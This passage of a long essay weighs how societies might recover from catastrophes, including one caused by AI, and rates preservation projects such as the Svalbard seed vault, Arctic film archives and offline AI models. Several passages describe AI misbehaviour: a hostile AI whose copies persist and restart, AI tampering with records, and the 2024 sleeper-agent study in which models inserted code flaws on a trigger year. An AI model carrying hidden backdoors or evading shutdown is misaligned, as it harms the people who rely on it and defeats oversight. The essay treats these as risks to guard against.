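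Jehn acknowledges that no society went through these three stages at these speeds. The estimate also assumes that conditions are favourable and that each stage eventually happens, so it gives a recovery time but not the odds of recovery. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial complexity is fairly likely, because several regions reached it independently, but is unsure whether industry would return.

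Rodriguez's average wait before any speed-up is twice as long as Jehn's total. Jehn's figures describe people who had to work everything out for the first time. People who can copy others can move much faster. China, for example, cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in roughly 50 years, but it could buy machines from countries that already had industry. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have the designs but no suppliers, so their pace would probably fall between China's and that of the first industrial countries.

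In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill assumes a smaller loss of knowledge, according to a summary of the book's chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World. Even if 99% of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as lived in 2500 BC, and they would still have tools, buildings, libraries and some experts. MacAskill thinks they would probably industrialize again, although it could take centuries and would be harder without easily accessible coal.

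What We Owe The Future includes an important objection to the comparison with 2500 BC. 80 million people who had grown up in villages could feed themselves, but 80 million survivors scattered among ruined cities might not be able to. Similarly, a six-year-old can be healthy at 20 kilograms, but an adult whose weight fell that low would die. The population figure shows only that a world with so few people can support complex societies.

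Haydn Belfield, who studies risks to humanity's survival, wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). Summarising it in a comment on the A Happier World video, Belfield says a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be impossible to recover from, but can't rule out either. Belfield is more concerned about the ethics and politics that would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. Counting factories and power stations would not measure that kind of loss.

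### A model that assumes recovery

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated 1,000 years of collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures. In their model, a civilization uses up a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then stays inactive for a set number of years (the recovery delay) and restarts with a set share of its original resources (the recovery fraction).

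In one future, a low-impact society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is inactive for 100 years, then restarts with 60 units and uses them up in 24 years. This cycle of 100 inactive years and 24 active years repeats, so the society is active for only about 38% of the millennium.

Blanco and colleagues found that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually mattered most in the futures that collapse. For the low-impact society, however, their equations imply that raising the recovery fraction from 0.1 to 0.8 would make it active 70% of the time, while cutting the delay from 100 years to five would make it active about 87% of the time but cause far more collapses. The better choice depends on whether people mind frequent collapses more than long ones.

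The model can't estimate the odds of recovery, because every collapsed civilization in it restarts after a delay. The researchers chose these delays, which range from 0 to 100 years, to suit their imagined futures instead of measuring them in real collapses. The model also can't show how much saving knowledge would help. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results, since a civilization counts as active whenever it has resources, even if it has forgotten how to use them.

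### Profile A: infrastructure fails

None of these estimates fits a disaster that cuts off electricity but leaves most people alive. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder after about a lifetime, when everyone who ran the old systems has died. In profile A, nearly all of those people would be alive on the first day, so recovery would depend on whether they could restore enough of those systems before they starved or scattered.

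Vietnam, like Japan's bombed cities, is a useful precedent. In a 2011 study, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found that the Vietnamese districts the United States had bombed most heavily were no poorer than the others about 25 years after the war. The Iberian restart is the best evidence on how the power system would recover.

If most equipment were intact, some electricity could return within days or weeks, followed by water pumping, radio and some rail transport. If attackers had destroyed many large transformers, restoring full service could take years.

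In a worldwide failure, no country could rely on imports the way Japan did, and a city without power or deliveries could last months at most. In that case, the Hohokam, whose population fell after their canals failed, may be a better guide than Hiroshima.

### Profile B: many people die

The Black Death is the closest precedent for an AI-assisted pandemic. Courts, local government and common trades would probably recover first, as they did after the plague. The population would take longest to recover, perhaps centuries, but that need not delay the recovery of electricity or medicine if enough trained people remained.

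Rare skills are the most likely to be lost. If 1,000 people can do a particular job and a pandemic kills 99% of humanity at random, about ten of them would survive, probably on different continents. If only 50 people could do the job, there would be a 60% chance that all of them died. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave about 25 of the 50, enough to train others if they could find one another. MacAskill is right that some engineers and chemists would survive even the worst case, but an industry needs the right combination of specialists to survive.

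The medieval comparison understates the difficulty of keeping machinery running, since a chemical plant or nuclear reactor needs trained staff from the first day. If too few came to work, the power could fail, and the survivors would then also face profile A's problems.

### Profile C: people and infrastructure are both lost

Greece after the palaces and Britain after Rome are the most relevant cases here, since both lost population, trade and craft skills together. The estimates of Rodriguez and Jehn also come closest to applying here, though farmers in many countries would probably survive even a terrible war. Local authority, farming and simple metalwork would return first. People could make repairs with salvaged steel for generations, but chemicals, large machines and long-distance trade would require many specialists and a population able to support them.

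Literate survivors could skip centuries of invention, but they might still go centuries without enough customers to support a technology, as Britain did with the potter's wheel after Roman rule ended. If any large region kept its industry intact, recovery elsewhere would look more like Japan's than Britain's, so the final outcome depends more on the least damaged region than on the worst-hit ones.

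### Profile D: people lose the AI they rely on

Modern cases such as Fogbank and the TriStar fit this profile better than ancient ones, because an organisation struggles to do work it once did while people keep their homes, governments and power stations. Jobs that older staff remember doing without AI would return first, probably within months. Skills that nobody had practised for a decade would take longer to replace.

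Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related trap, in which an organisation still has the authority to shut an AI system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services without it. Managers might then leave a dangerous system on. If a government shut it down or an attack disabled it, the organisation would have to rebuild its manual methods during an emergency.

Recovering from an AI catastrophe could be harder than remaking Fogbank, for two reasons. First, many industries might lose the same AI systems on the same day and compete for the same few experts, while the weapons agency had plenty of outside help. Second, Americans had made Fogbank before. If AI has designed a process that no person ever carried out or understood, people would have no earlier skill to recover. They would have to go back to an older process or work out the new one from its remains.

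### A hostile system that survives

All four profiles assume that no hostile AI remains in control. The damage might continue even then, since Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a single action could start failures that spread through connected systems without further help from AI. Survivors of that kind of disaster could rebuild much as they would after an accident. Recovery would be very different if the AI were still running, or if someone could restart it.

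Even infrequent repeat attacks can do great harm. If rebuilding takes 30 years and each year brings a 2% chance of a new attack, the chance of finishing without one is about 55%. At 0.2% a year, it is about 94%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why survivors might put scarce effort into finding and removing a hostile system before restoring everything it could reach.

Like the plague, a dangerous AI system could come back repeatedly. It needs electricity and computers, so a long power failure would stop most copies, but a copy on a disk could last for years and start again when somebody restored the power. The danger could therefore grow as recovery succeeded, which was not true of the plague in the same way. A system that controlled its own power supply and could repair its own machines would be a harder problem, and no past collapse is a good guide to it.

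People might also regain their living standards without regaining control, so estimates should give separate odds for each. Suppose each has a 90% chance. The chance of both is 81% if the two are independent, but it could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how they are correlated.

### Computers and records that people no longer trust

After an attack by AI, engineers would have to check whether the AI had altered their software or records, which they can simply reuse after an ordinary power cut. A power company might need to reinstall its control systems from copies made before the attack and check every replacement part that contained a chip. This would slow the restart even where all the equipment still worked.

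Missing records may be easier to recover from than false ones. The Bank of Japan's branch in Hiroshima reopened within days of the bomb, although most of its account records had burned. According to What We Owe The Future, customers could withdraw money on their word alone. Everyone there knew the records were gone, but if an AI system had changed some balances without anyone noticing, honest customers and clerks would disagree, and neither could prove their case.

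Medieval Europe had a milder problem with false records. Monks forged so many land charters that historians still argue about which are genuine, yet courts continued to settle land disputes because they could use witnesses, older copies and local memory. Survivors of an AI catastrophe could do much the same, and printed books from before the catastrophe would be especially valuable because nobody can alter them remotely. Survivors could also test some information, such as a recipe for soap, which would soon fail if it were false. Errors in medical reference books would be harder to catch, since a slightly wrong dose might kill many patients before anyone suspected the book.

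### AI as a tool for rebuilding

AI could also speed up recovery. Developers have released many models that people can run on their own computers without an internet connection. A village with a working laptop and a small solar panel could use such a model to translate a manual, explain an unfamiliar word or suggest why a pump has stopped.

Nobody has tested this with people who have only salvaged tools, so it is unknown how much it would help. A model trained on texts may lack details that the texts left out, such as the impurity in Fogbank or the feel of a good mortar. It could still suggest experiments and help interpret the results, which would save time if materials were plentiful. Its answers would be most dangerous where mistakes take years to appear.

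Reliance on the model could also recreate profile D. The surviving computers would wear out long before anyone could make modern replacements, so people would need to use the model to train themselves while it lasted. After a catastrophe caused by AI, many survivors might also refuse to switch a model on. They would be right to worry about some models, but a small one without a network connection could do much less harm than the systems that caused the disaster.

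### A second attempt at advanced AI

If industry recovered, people could try to build advanced AI again, and some would want to ban it. Rodriguez doubts that survivors would reject technology as a whole, because every group would have to agree and keep to the decision for centuries, despite the benefits of breaking it. Countries have banned blinding lasers, for example, but developers responded with lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A ban on advanced AI alone would require people to give up much less, since a society can have tractors and antibiotics without it, but it would still need enforcement in every country able to make or salvage enough chips.

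The hopeful view is that a setback would give people more time to prevent another catastrophe. Chips would be scarce, so governments could see who had large numbers of them and limit their use. Researchers could continue to study safety with small models and mathematics while nobody had the computing power to build a dangerous system. People would also have seen the danger for themselves, and disasters have led to lasting precautions before. In 1377, about 30 years after the Black Death arrived, the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from infected places wait a month before entering.

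A delay in AI development helps only if people use it to catch up on safety research. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, and a catastrophe would reduce both. If AI development and safety research stopped together for 20 years and then restarted together, people would face the same problem 20 years later.

Survivors who rebuilt AI might be in a worse position to manage its risks. Papers and copies of models would preserve much of the knowledge needed to build AI, so a second attempt could go faster than the first once chips were available. Skill in testing and controlling AI is newer, and fewer people have it. It also depends on working institutions, such as laboratories that share results and governments that can inspect them. After a catastrophe, rival governments might see AI as the quickest way to rebuild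 or defend themselves, and have little patience for safety tests.

Belfield's concern about politics is especially serious here because a government that took power during an emergency might build its own aims into the AI systems it developed, which could help it stay in power. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft similarly worries that a recovered society might have worse values than ours and use AI to entrench them. Another reader points out that old weapons could survive. A society might therefore have to manage nuclear weapons and a new race to build AI before it had regained its earlier wealth or stability.

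The argument that a disaster would gain time is strongest if the disaster is short and leaves governments, universities and most researchers in place, because people would then have the warning and the means to act on it. After a deep collapse lasting several generations, the argument that the world would be worse prepared is stronger, because the fear would have faded and the experienced safety researchers would be dead. Their successors might know from books that an AI system had once caused a catastrophe, but not how to recognise another one like it.

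## Preservation projects judged against the record

A handful of organisations store seeds, books and computer code against disaster, and others keep old skills alive by using them. Few had an AI catastrophe in mind. The record of past losses suggests five tests of how much each project would help after one:

- Many copies exist, in places that one disaster or one government could not destroy together.
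- Enough people practise the skill to pass it on.
- Somebody will keep needing the skill, or paying for it.
- A person who is not a specialist can follow the instructions.
- People can use what the project has saved without a network or rare equipment.

A project can be worthwhile without passing all five. A packet of wheat seed would be valuable to people who already know how to farm, even though no one could learn farming from it.

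### The Seed Vault and the Syrian war

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault has already helped a research centre recover from a war. Norway opened the vault in 2008 inside a mountain on Svalbard, an island group about halfway between the Norwegian mainland and the North Pole. Genebanks, which keep seeds of many crop varieties for breeders and researchers, store duplicates of their collections there free of charge. By June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026).

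ICARDA, an international centre for farming in dry regions, was one of the first depositors in the Svalbard seed vault. Its genebank was near Aleppo in Syria. After war broke out in 2011, its staff kept the generators running and kept packing seeds for Svalbard, as some of the people involved recall in *Out of Syria*. The last of the staff had to leave in 2014. Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard* reports that by then they had sent duplicates of 83% of the pre-war collection to the vault and another 13,939 samples to Turkey.

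ICARDA took back about 116,000 seed samples from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in 2015, 2017 and 2019, according to the *Annual Progress Report 2025* from NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank, which runs the vault. ICARDA's staff grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco to produce fresh ones. By the last withdrawal, they had already returned new seed for 42,729 samples, according to the vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*.

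The rescue worked because skilled people survived as well as the seeds. In an interview with Nature Middle East (2020), a member of the centre says it was easy to move experienced staff from Aleppo to Lebanon, and that government money and facilities were critical. *Safeguarding a global seed heritage from Syria to Svalbard* (Westengen, Lusty and colleagues, 2020) also credits an international system of science, funding and cooperation. The last 36 boxes left Svalbard on an airliner. Because the rescue relied on institutions and transport that still worked, it is good evidence that the vault helps after a regional disaster, but much weaker evidence about a worldwide one.

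The vault could not feed people in the first years after a catastrophe. A sample contains about 500 seeds, enough to sow a couple of square metres of wheat. If farmers harvested 30 seeds for each one they sowed, they could sow a hectare after three harvests and a million hectares after seven. Most survivors would do better with grain from the nearest barn. The vault would be more useful later, when breeders needed a variety that resisted a new disease, or when farmers who had always bought hybrid maize needed a kind they could resow every year.

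The Svalbard seed vault also has gaps. NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that potatoes and bananas seldom or never produce seed, and that coffee, cocoa and coconut seeds die when dried and frozen. Only the genebank that deposited a sample may withdraw it, so if that genebank no longer existed, survivors could disagree over who was entitled to the seeds. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* says that rock and permafrost would keep the seeds frozen even without power. However, an uncooled mine nearby stays at about −4°C, and the seeds would age faster at that temperature than at −18°C, where they keep best. Even at −18°C they eventually die, and genebanks have to send replacements.

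Norway spent about €8.3 million building the vault and another €20 million improving it, partly because meltwater had leaked into the entrance tunnel. Running it costs about €1 million a year. If that cost has been steady, the total by 2026 was around €46 million, or €33 per sample.

### Film in an Arctic mine

The uncooled mine belongs to a different project, the Arctic World Archive, which stores data on film. The Norwegian company Piql started it in 2017. Arctic World Archive's *Preserve your legacy for a thousand years* says the archive became an independent foundation in 2025 and lists prices from €139 for a share of a reel and €8,900 for a whole reel. The reporter for the BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* walked 300 metres into the mountain by head-torch and found a shipping container stacked with silver packets of film. The archive expects the film to last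 at least 1,000 years without electricity, and Piql prints instructions for reading the data on the film itself.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code, is the best-known customer. It copied every active public project on the site as of 2 February 2020, about 21 terabytes, onto 186 reels. Most of the data is stored as compressed patterns similar to QR codes. According to a guide quoted in IFLScience's *An apocalypse-proof Arctic vault has just received 21 trillion bytes of code*, decoding these without a computer would be "very tedious and difficult".

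The digital preservation specialist David Rosenthal mocked the plan in *Seeds Or Code?* (2019), a blog post in which survivors find a nuclear submarine, sail to Svalbard, pick the lock and photograph the film with a solar-powered computer. He estimates that scanning 24 terabytes would take them 383 days, at 2,900 bytes a frame and four seconds a frame. At that rate it would take more than 1,000 years, so his estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000. But the frames must also hold far more than 2,900 bytes, or each reel would need about 40 million of them, so the real scanning time is uncertain. The journey would clearly be difficult. His later talk, *Archival Storage* (2025), points out that even the last leg, from Tromsø in northern Norway, crosses 591 miles of stormy sea.

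The director of GitHub's archive programme replied under the post that the film would mainly interest historians, but could also speed up the recovery of software, because computers can last much longer than the disks that hold their programs. The programme has also put copies of the most widely used projects in libraries, including the Bodleian in Oxford. Rosenthal then asked what disaster would destroy all the copies that were easier to reach, yet leave survivors able to get to Svalbard and read the film. Nobody in the discussion suggested a convincing example for the near future.

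The most useful part for rebuilding is the Tech Tree, which GitHub added later. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes it as a mostly human-readable selection of works on software, computers and the technologies behind them, along with the text of Wikipedia in five languages. Survivors could read it with a magnifier, but they would have to reach the mine first. GitHub would help more survivors by printing the main works and sending sets to a few hundred ordinary libraries.

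### Ceramic tablets, bookshelves and memory cards

The ceramicist Martin Kunze chose a medium that is much easier to read. His project, Memory of Mankind, engraves text on ceramic tablets 20 cm square, which resist acid and heat up to 1,300°C. Each holds up to five million characters, legible with a ten-times magnifier. The American Ceramic Society's *Ceramic tablets may help preserve the world's knowledge for future generations* equates this to five 400-page books, while ZME Science's *Memory of Mankind* says one. Five is closer, since a page has roughly 2,500 characters. The thousand most important books, which Kunze wants help choosing, would therefore fit on about 200 tablets.

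The tablets are going into a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria, along with dictionaries and thousands of labelled pictures for readers who don't know today's languages. The mine's entrance will slowly close by itself, and Kunze hands out ceramic tokens with a map. This suits his aim of reaching people a million years from now. But somebody trying to make soap 20 years after a catastrophe would be unlikely to own a token or be able to dig out a salt mine. The collection also includes newspaper editorials and personal memories, which are worth keeping but would not help much with rebuilding. The same technique could produce durable technical handbooks for village schools.

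The Long Now Foundation, a Californian group that encourages long-term thinking, is collecting printed books for its *Manual for Civilization*. Its *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* describes about 1,000 volumes on the shelves of the Interval, the foundation's bar in San Francisco, which has space for 3,500. Anyone who can read could use them, but only one of the four categories covers practical skills such as midwifery and toolmaking. The others are long-term thinking, science fiction and great works of culture. The foundation says it mainly wants to start a conversation about what matters, and a single collection in an earthquake zone is better suited to that than to surviving a disaster. However, many of the titles are also in other libraries, and the list could help a librarian elsewhere decide what to buy. The foundation also hoped to raise about $100,000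 to scan the books and put them online.

An offline copy of Wikipedia is much cheaper than a reel of GitHub's film. The English edition with pictures takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, about the same as one reel, and the free program Kiwix lets people read it on a phone or laptop without a connection. It fits on a small memory card, so the price of one reel would buy several hundred copies. But memory cards can lose their data after a decade or so without power, and printing is hardly practical. In 2015 the artist Michael Mandiberg calculated that the English text would fill 7,473 volumes.

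Wikipedia is also less useful as a manual than its size suggests, because its rules are against how-to instructions. An article on a chemical usually explains how manufacturers make it but doesn't give steps a beginner could follow. A card that also held repair manuals, medical handbooks and farming guides would be more useful, as would a printed copy of a practical guide such as Dartnell's *The Knowledge*.

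### Glass that lasts, and discs that nobody can alter

Microsoft's Project Silica writes data inside glass with very short laser pulses. In 2019 the company stored the film *Superman* on a piece the size of a drinks coaster. The glass should survive for thousands of years without maintenance. However, the writing equipment fills a rack, and Rosenthal's *Archival Storage* puts the price of a suitable laser at $50,000 or more. To read the data, people need a polarised-light microscope, a computer and the right software.

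Rosenthal thinks that Silica is more likely to succeed commercially than rival long-life media, but that its chances still aren't great because only the largest cloud companies are likely to buy it. He also points out that fire, flood, ransomware or a dishonest employee could destroy a single copy, even one on the toughest material.

The machine that reads glass can't write to it, so malicious software can't change the data, which is especially important after an AI attack. Ordinary recordable DVDs share this advantage at a tiny fraction of the price, because a drive can write to them only once. Rosenthal has read good data from cheap DVDs nearly 18 years old that he stored without special care. Survivors would still need working drives, which are becoming rarer as people stop buying discs.

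### Skills that people keep by using them

Storage does not keep people in practice, but periodic rebuilding can. The most famous example is the grand shrine at Ise, in central Japan, which carpenters first rebuilt in 690 and rebuilt for the 62nd time in 2013. The twenty-year interval is short enough that someone can help as an apprentice and take charge the next time. It is also regular, and regular intervals made a skill much easier to keep in the simulation by Arinyo i Prats and colleagues.

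Even so, civil wars stopped the rebuilding in the fifteenth century, and it did not resume for more than 120 years. The priests revived it because they still wanted the shrine and could hire carpenters who had kept working elsewhere, although some details of the design probably changed. The 2013 rebuilding cost about 55 billion yen (more than €400 million at the time), roughly nine times what Norway has spent on the Seed Vault. Its funders want a shrine, and the rebuilding would be poor value as disaster preparation.

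Since 2017, the British charity Heritage Crafts has published a Red List of crafts with too few practitioners or trainees to continue. The first edition listed sieve making as extinct in Britain, but people have since taken it up again. The list comes close to counting each craft's effective population. A similar count for industrial skills, such as winding large transformers, would probably be more useful after a catastrophe, because fewer hobbyists keep those skills going.

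The US Navy also decided that it had dropped a skill too soon. In the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed good enough, its academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because of the danger of cyberattacks. Restarting was easy because merchant officers had never stopped learning the method. The first students had only a few hours of lessons, so they may not have been able to rely on the method at sea. They would also need a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables of star positions.

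Operating machinery by hand is a more urgent skill in profile A, where infrastructure fails, and in profile D, where people lose the AI they rely on. When ransomware disabled computers at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, workers ran some plants manually from printed instructions, and retired employees came back to help. In 2023 hackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the water company's staff switched to manual control. Both organisations were lucky to still have manual controls and people who knew how to use them. A plant that had removed its hand-operated valves to save money, or had only ever run under AI control, would not have this option.

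### Recovery drills

Organisations can test manual operation by practising it. In November 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA held an exercise on Plum Island, off New York, in which engineers had to restart a small grid while another team attacked its control systems. This tested more than a discussion could, because the engineers had to make real equipment work. But they had vehicles, food and outside support, which survivors of a real catastrophe might lack.

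Rebuilding an industry is much harder to rehearse. In 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites set out to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. His first attempt to smelt iron, guided partly by a sixteenth-century textbook, produced metal too brittle to use, and he finished the smelting in a microwave oven. After nine months and nearly £1,200, he had a toaster that worked for about five seconds. This was an art project by one person with little experience, so it is weak evidence of what a team of engineers could do. But it quickly exposed a step that he had not learned from the textbook alone.

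Larger drills have been proposed but not run. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invited projects in which teams would try to rebuild important technology with only the tools and knowledge that survivors would have. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund collapsed with it. Another proposal that year was to fill prototype containers with machines and books, test them on people with various skills until at least 10% of the trials succeeded, and then bury 10,000 containers. The low target suggests that the proposer expected the task to be very difficult.

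A drill would be most informative if it tested written instructions with and without an experienced worker. Organisers could give 20 teams the same books and scrap metal, then assign an experienced machinist to ten of them at random. If only those ten made a working lathe, that would show that books alone are a poor way to preserve machining. If all 20 succeeded, stored books would be much more useful than the evidence from Fogbank suggests.

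For profile D, a drill could be as simple as asking a hospital department or a power company's planning office to work without AI for a day. Managers could record which jobs stopped and how many mistakes people made, and repeat the drill each year to see whether the results got worse.

### Offline AI models as a store of know-how

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has released its parameters, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. Its size in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with eight billion parameters at four bits each takes up about 4 gigabytes, so it fits on one DVD and can run on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, also at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised processors.

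Power needs differ just as much. A 100-watt solar panel in a sunny place might produce 450 watt-hours a day, enough to run a 50-watt laptop for nine hours. A large server that draws six kilowatts would use the same energy in under five minutes. Survivors of a long power failure would therefore mostly run small models, which store fewer facts and make more mistakes than the ones people are used to.

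Someone who doesn't understand an instruction can ask an offline model for a simpler one, which most archives can't provide. The model can't watch someone work and correct their grip as a teacher would, although some models can interpret photographs. It may also give a wrong temperature that sounds as certain as a right one. Storing the model with an offline library would let people check important answers against a written source.

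After an AI disaster, people would reasonably wonder whether anyone had tampered with their copy of a model. They could check it with a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. If libraries held lists of hashes printed before the disaster, survivors could confirm that their copy matched the original, provided they trusted the computer doing the calculation.

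A matching hash would not prove that the original was safe. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Such a hidden fault would be hard to find with a laptop in a village. The sensible precautions are to keep the model off any network, to have a person carry out any action it suggests, and to compare models from different developers. Agreement between models is only modest evidence that an answer is correct, because they may have learned the same error from the same texts.

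### Safety research and unmined coal

Some people concerned about AI have proposed preserving research on how to control it, in case a recovered society builds advanced AI again. They suggest storing papers on several media, from ordinary print to film kept in the Arctic, and hiding kits around the world. This would be cheap. At five cents a page, printing 10,000 papers averaging 20 pages each would cost $10,000 a set, and each set would fill 400 volumes of 500 pages.

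Most of those papers assume a reader who already works with AI, so a later generation might get more from a plain account of the catastrophe. It could describe what the system did, what the first signs were and which safeguards failed. The editors would have to be careful, because details that help readers recognise a dangerous system could also help them build one.

Papers alone don't preserve a skill, so a more ambitious proposal is to prepare refuges where safety researchers could continue their work for the rest of their lives. But a refuge might hold only a few researchers, and others would have to grow their food. After 30 years without advanced AI, the community might reasonably question whether to keep feeding them. Universities in many countries could preserve the skill more reliably by teaching it now, because their graduates would be spread out and could do other work too.

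Leaving coal in the ground is an attempt to preserve a resource instead of knowledge. The Future Fund wanted donors to be able to buy mines and retire them, which would also help the climate. The best purchases would be shallow seams near rivers, farmland and iron ore. The reserve could be fairly small. Supplying Britain's 1850 output of about 50 million tons a year for a century would take five billion tons, or about half a percent of proved reserves.

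Buying coal deposits is not enough to keep them unmined for centuries. American federal leases generally require the holder to produce coal, so a charity can't just buy one and leave the coal in the ground. If a charity closes a mine, other mines may sell more. A later government could also reopen the site during a shortage, well before any collapse.

Blanco and colleagues suggest, based on their collapse model, that using resources more slowly may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing outside hazards. But the model treats all resources as one stock, so donors can't use it to estimate the value of a coal seam.

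### How the projects compare

The ratings below are rough judgments. The last column gives the damage profiles in which each project would help most.

| Project | Dispersed copies | People in practice | Lasting demand | Non-specialists can follow | No network or rare equipment | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed Vault | Yes, with the genebanks' own collections | Yes, in genebanks | Yes | No | No, needs a ship or plane | A or C, if limited to some regions |
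| GitHub's Arctic film | Partly | No | Weak | Partly, in the Tech Tree | No | A or D, once power and transport return |
| Memory of Mankind | No | No | Weak | Partly | Yes, once someone reaches it | Distant descendants in C |
| *Manual for Civilization* | Partly, since other libraries hold many titles | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | A, B or C |
| Offline Wikipedia | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly, needs a phone and power | A, B or D |
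| Glass storage | Not yet | No | Uncertain | No | No | A or D, once power returns |
| Ise rebuilding | No | Yes | Yes | No, needs a teacher | Yes | C, for timber building |
| Celestial navigation | Yes | Yes | Partly | With training | Mostly | A or C |
| Manual control of power and water | Partly | Fewer each year | Yes | With training | Yes | A or D |
| Small offline AI models | Yes | No, but can help learners | Yes | Yes, with errors | Partly, needs a computer and power | A, B or D |
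| Safety research archive | Partly | Partly | Weak until AI returns | No | Yes, on paper | A second attempt at AI |
| Unmined coal | Yes | Yes, while mining continues | Yes | No | Only for shallow seams | C |

Most projects that store texts do not keep people practising the skills described, and the projects that do seldom produce instructions that outsiders can follow. Combining the two approaches would be cheap. For example, a water company could film its yearly drill in manual operation, correct the printed procedure wherever a new employee got stuck, and send copies to neighbouring companies.

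### Would the money be better spent on prevention?

The main objection to all this is that avoiding a catastrophe is better than recovering from one. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *r* the chance of recovering from it, the chance of a permanent loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe, *p*, is 10% and the chance of recovering from one, *r*, is 90%. The chance of a permanent loss is then 1%. Reducing *p* to 9% would lower it to 0.9%, and so would raising *r* to 91%. But reducing *p* would also prevent deaths in catastrophes from which the world would have recovered, so if the two improvements cost the same, prevention is the better choice.

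Preparing for recovery and preventing a catastrophe may not cost the same. Printing a few thousand handbooks or running a yearly drill is very cheap, whereas the same money would make little difference to a large prevention budget. Prevention can also fail. In *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (80,000 Hours, 2025), Dartnell asks whether people could "cushion the fall slightly" so that a society doesn't regress too far before it starts to recover. Doing so would save lives soon after the disaster, a benefit the formula leaves out because it counts only permanent losses.

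A second version of the objection is that governments should spend the money on keeping themselves running, since a working state can organise everything else. The Black Death supports this, and some governments already make useful preparations, such as Estonia, which keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg. But a surviving government can't restart a power station without engineers and spare parts, so continuity plans need to include them.

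Much of the best preparation serves these aims together. Manual controls, black-start tests and paper copies of essential procedures make an attack less damaging, help a state keep working, and speed up repairs after an ordinary storm. Utilities and governments can justify paying for them even if they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Million-year tablets and coal reserves are harder to justify as disaster preparation because they would help with rebuilding only after a very deep collapse.
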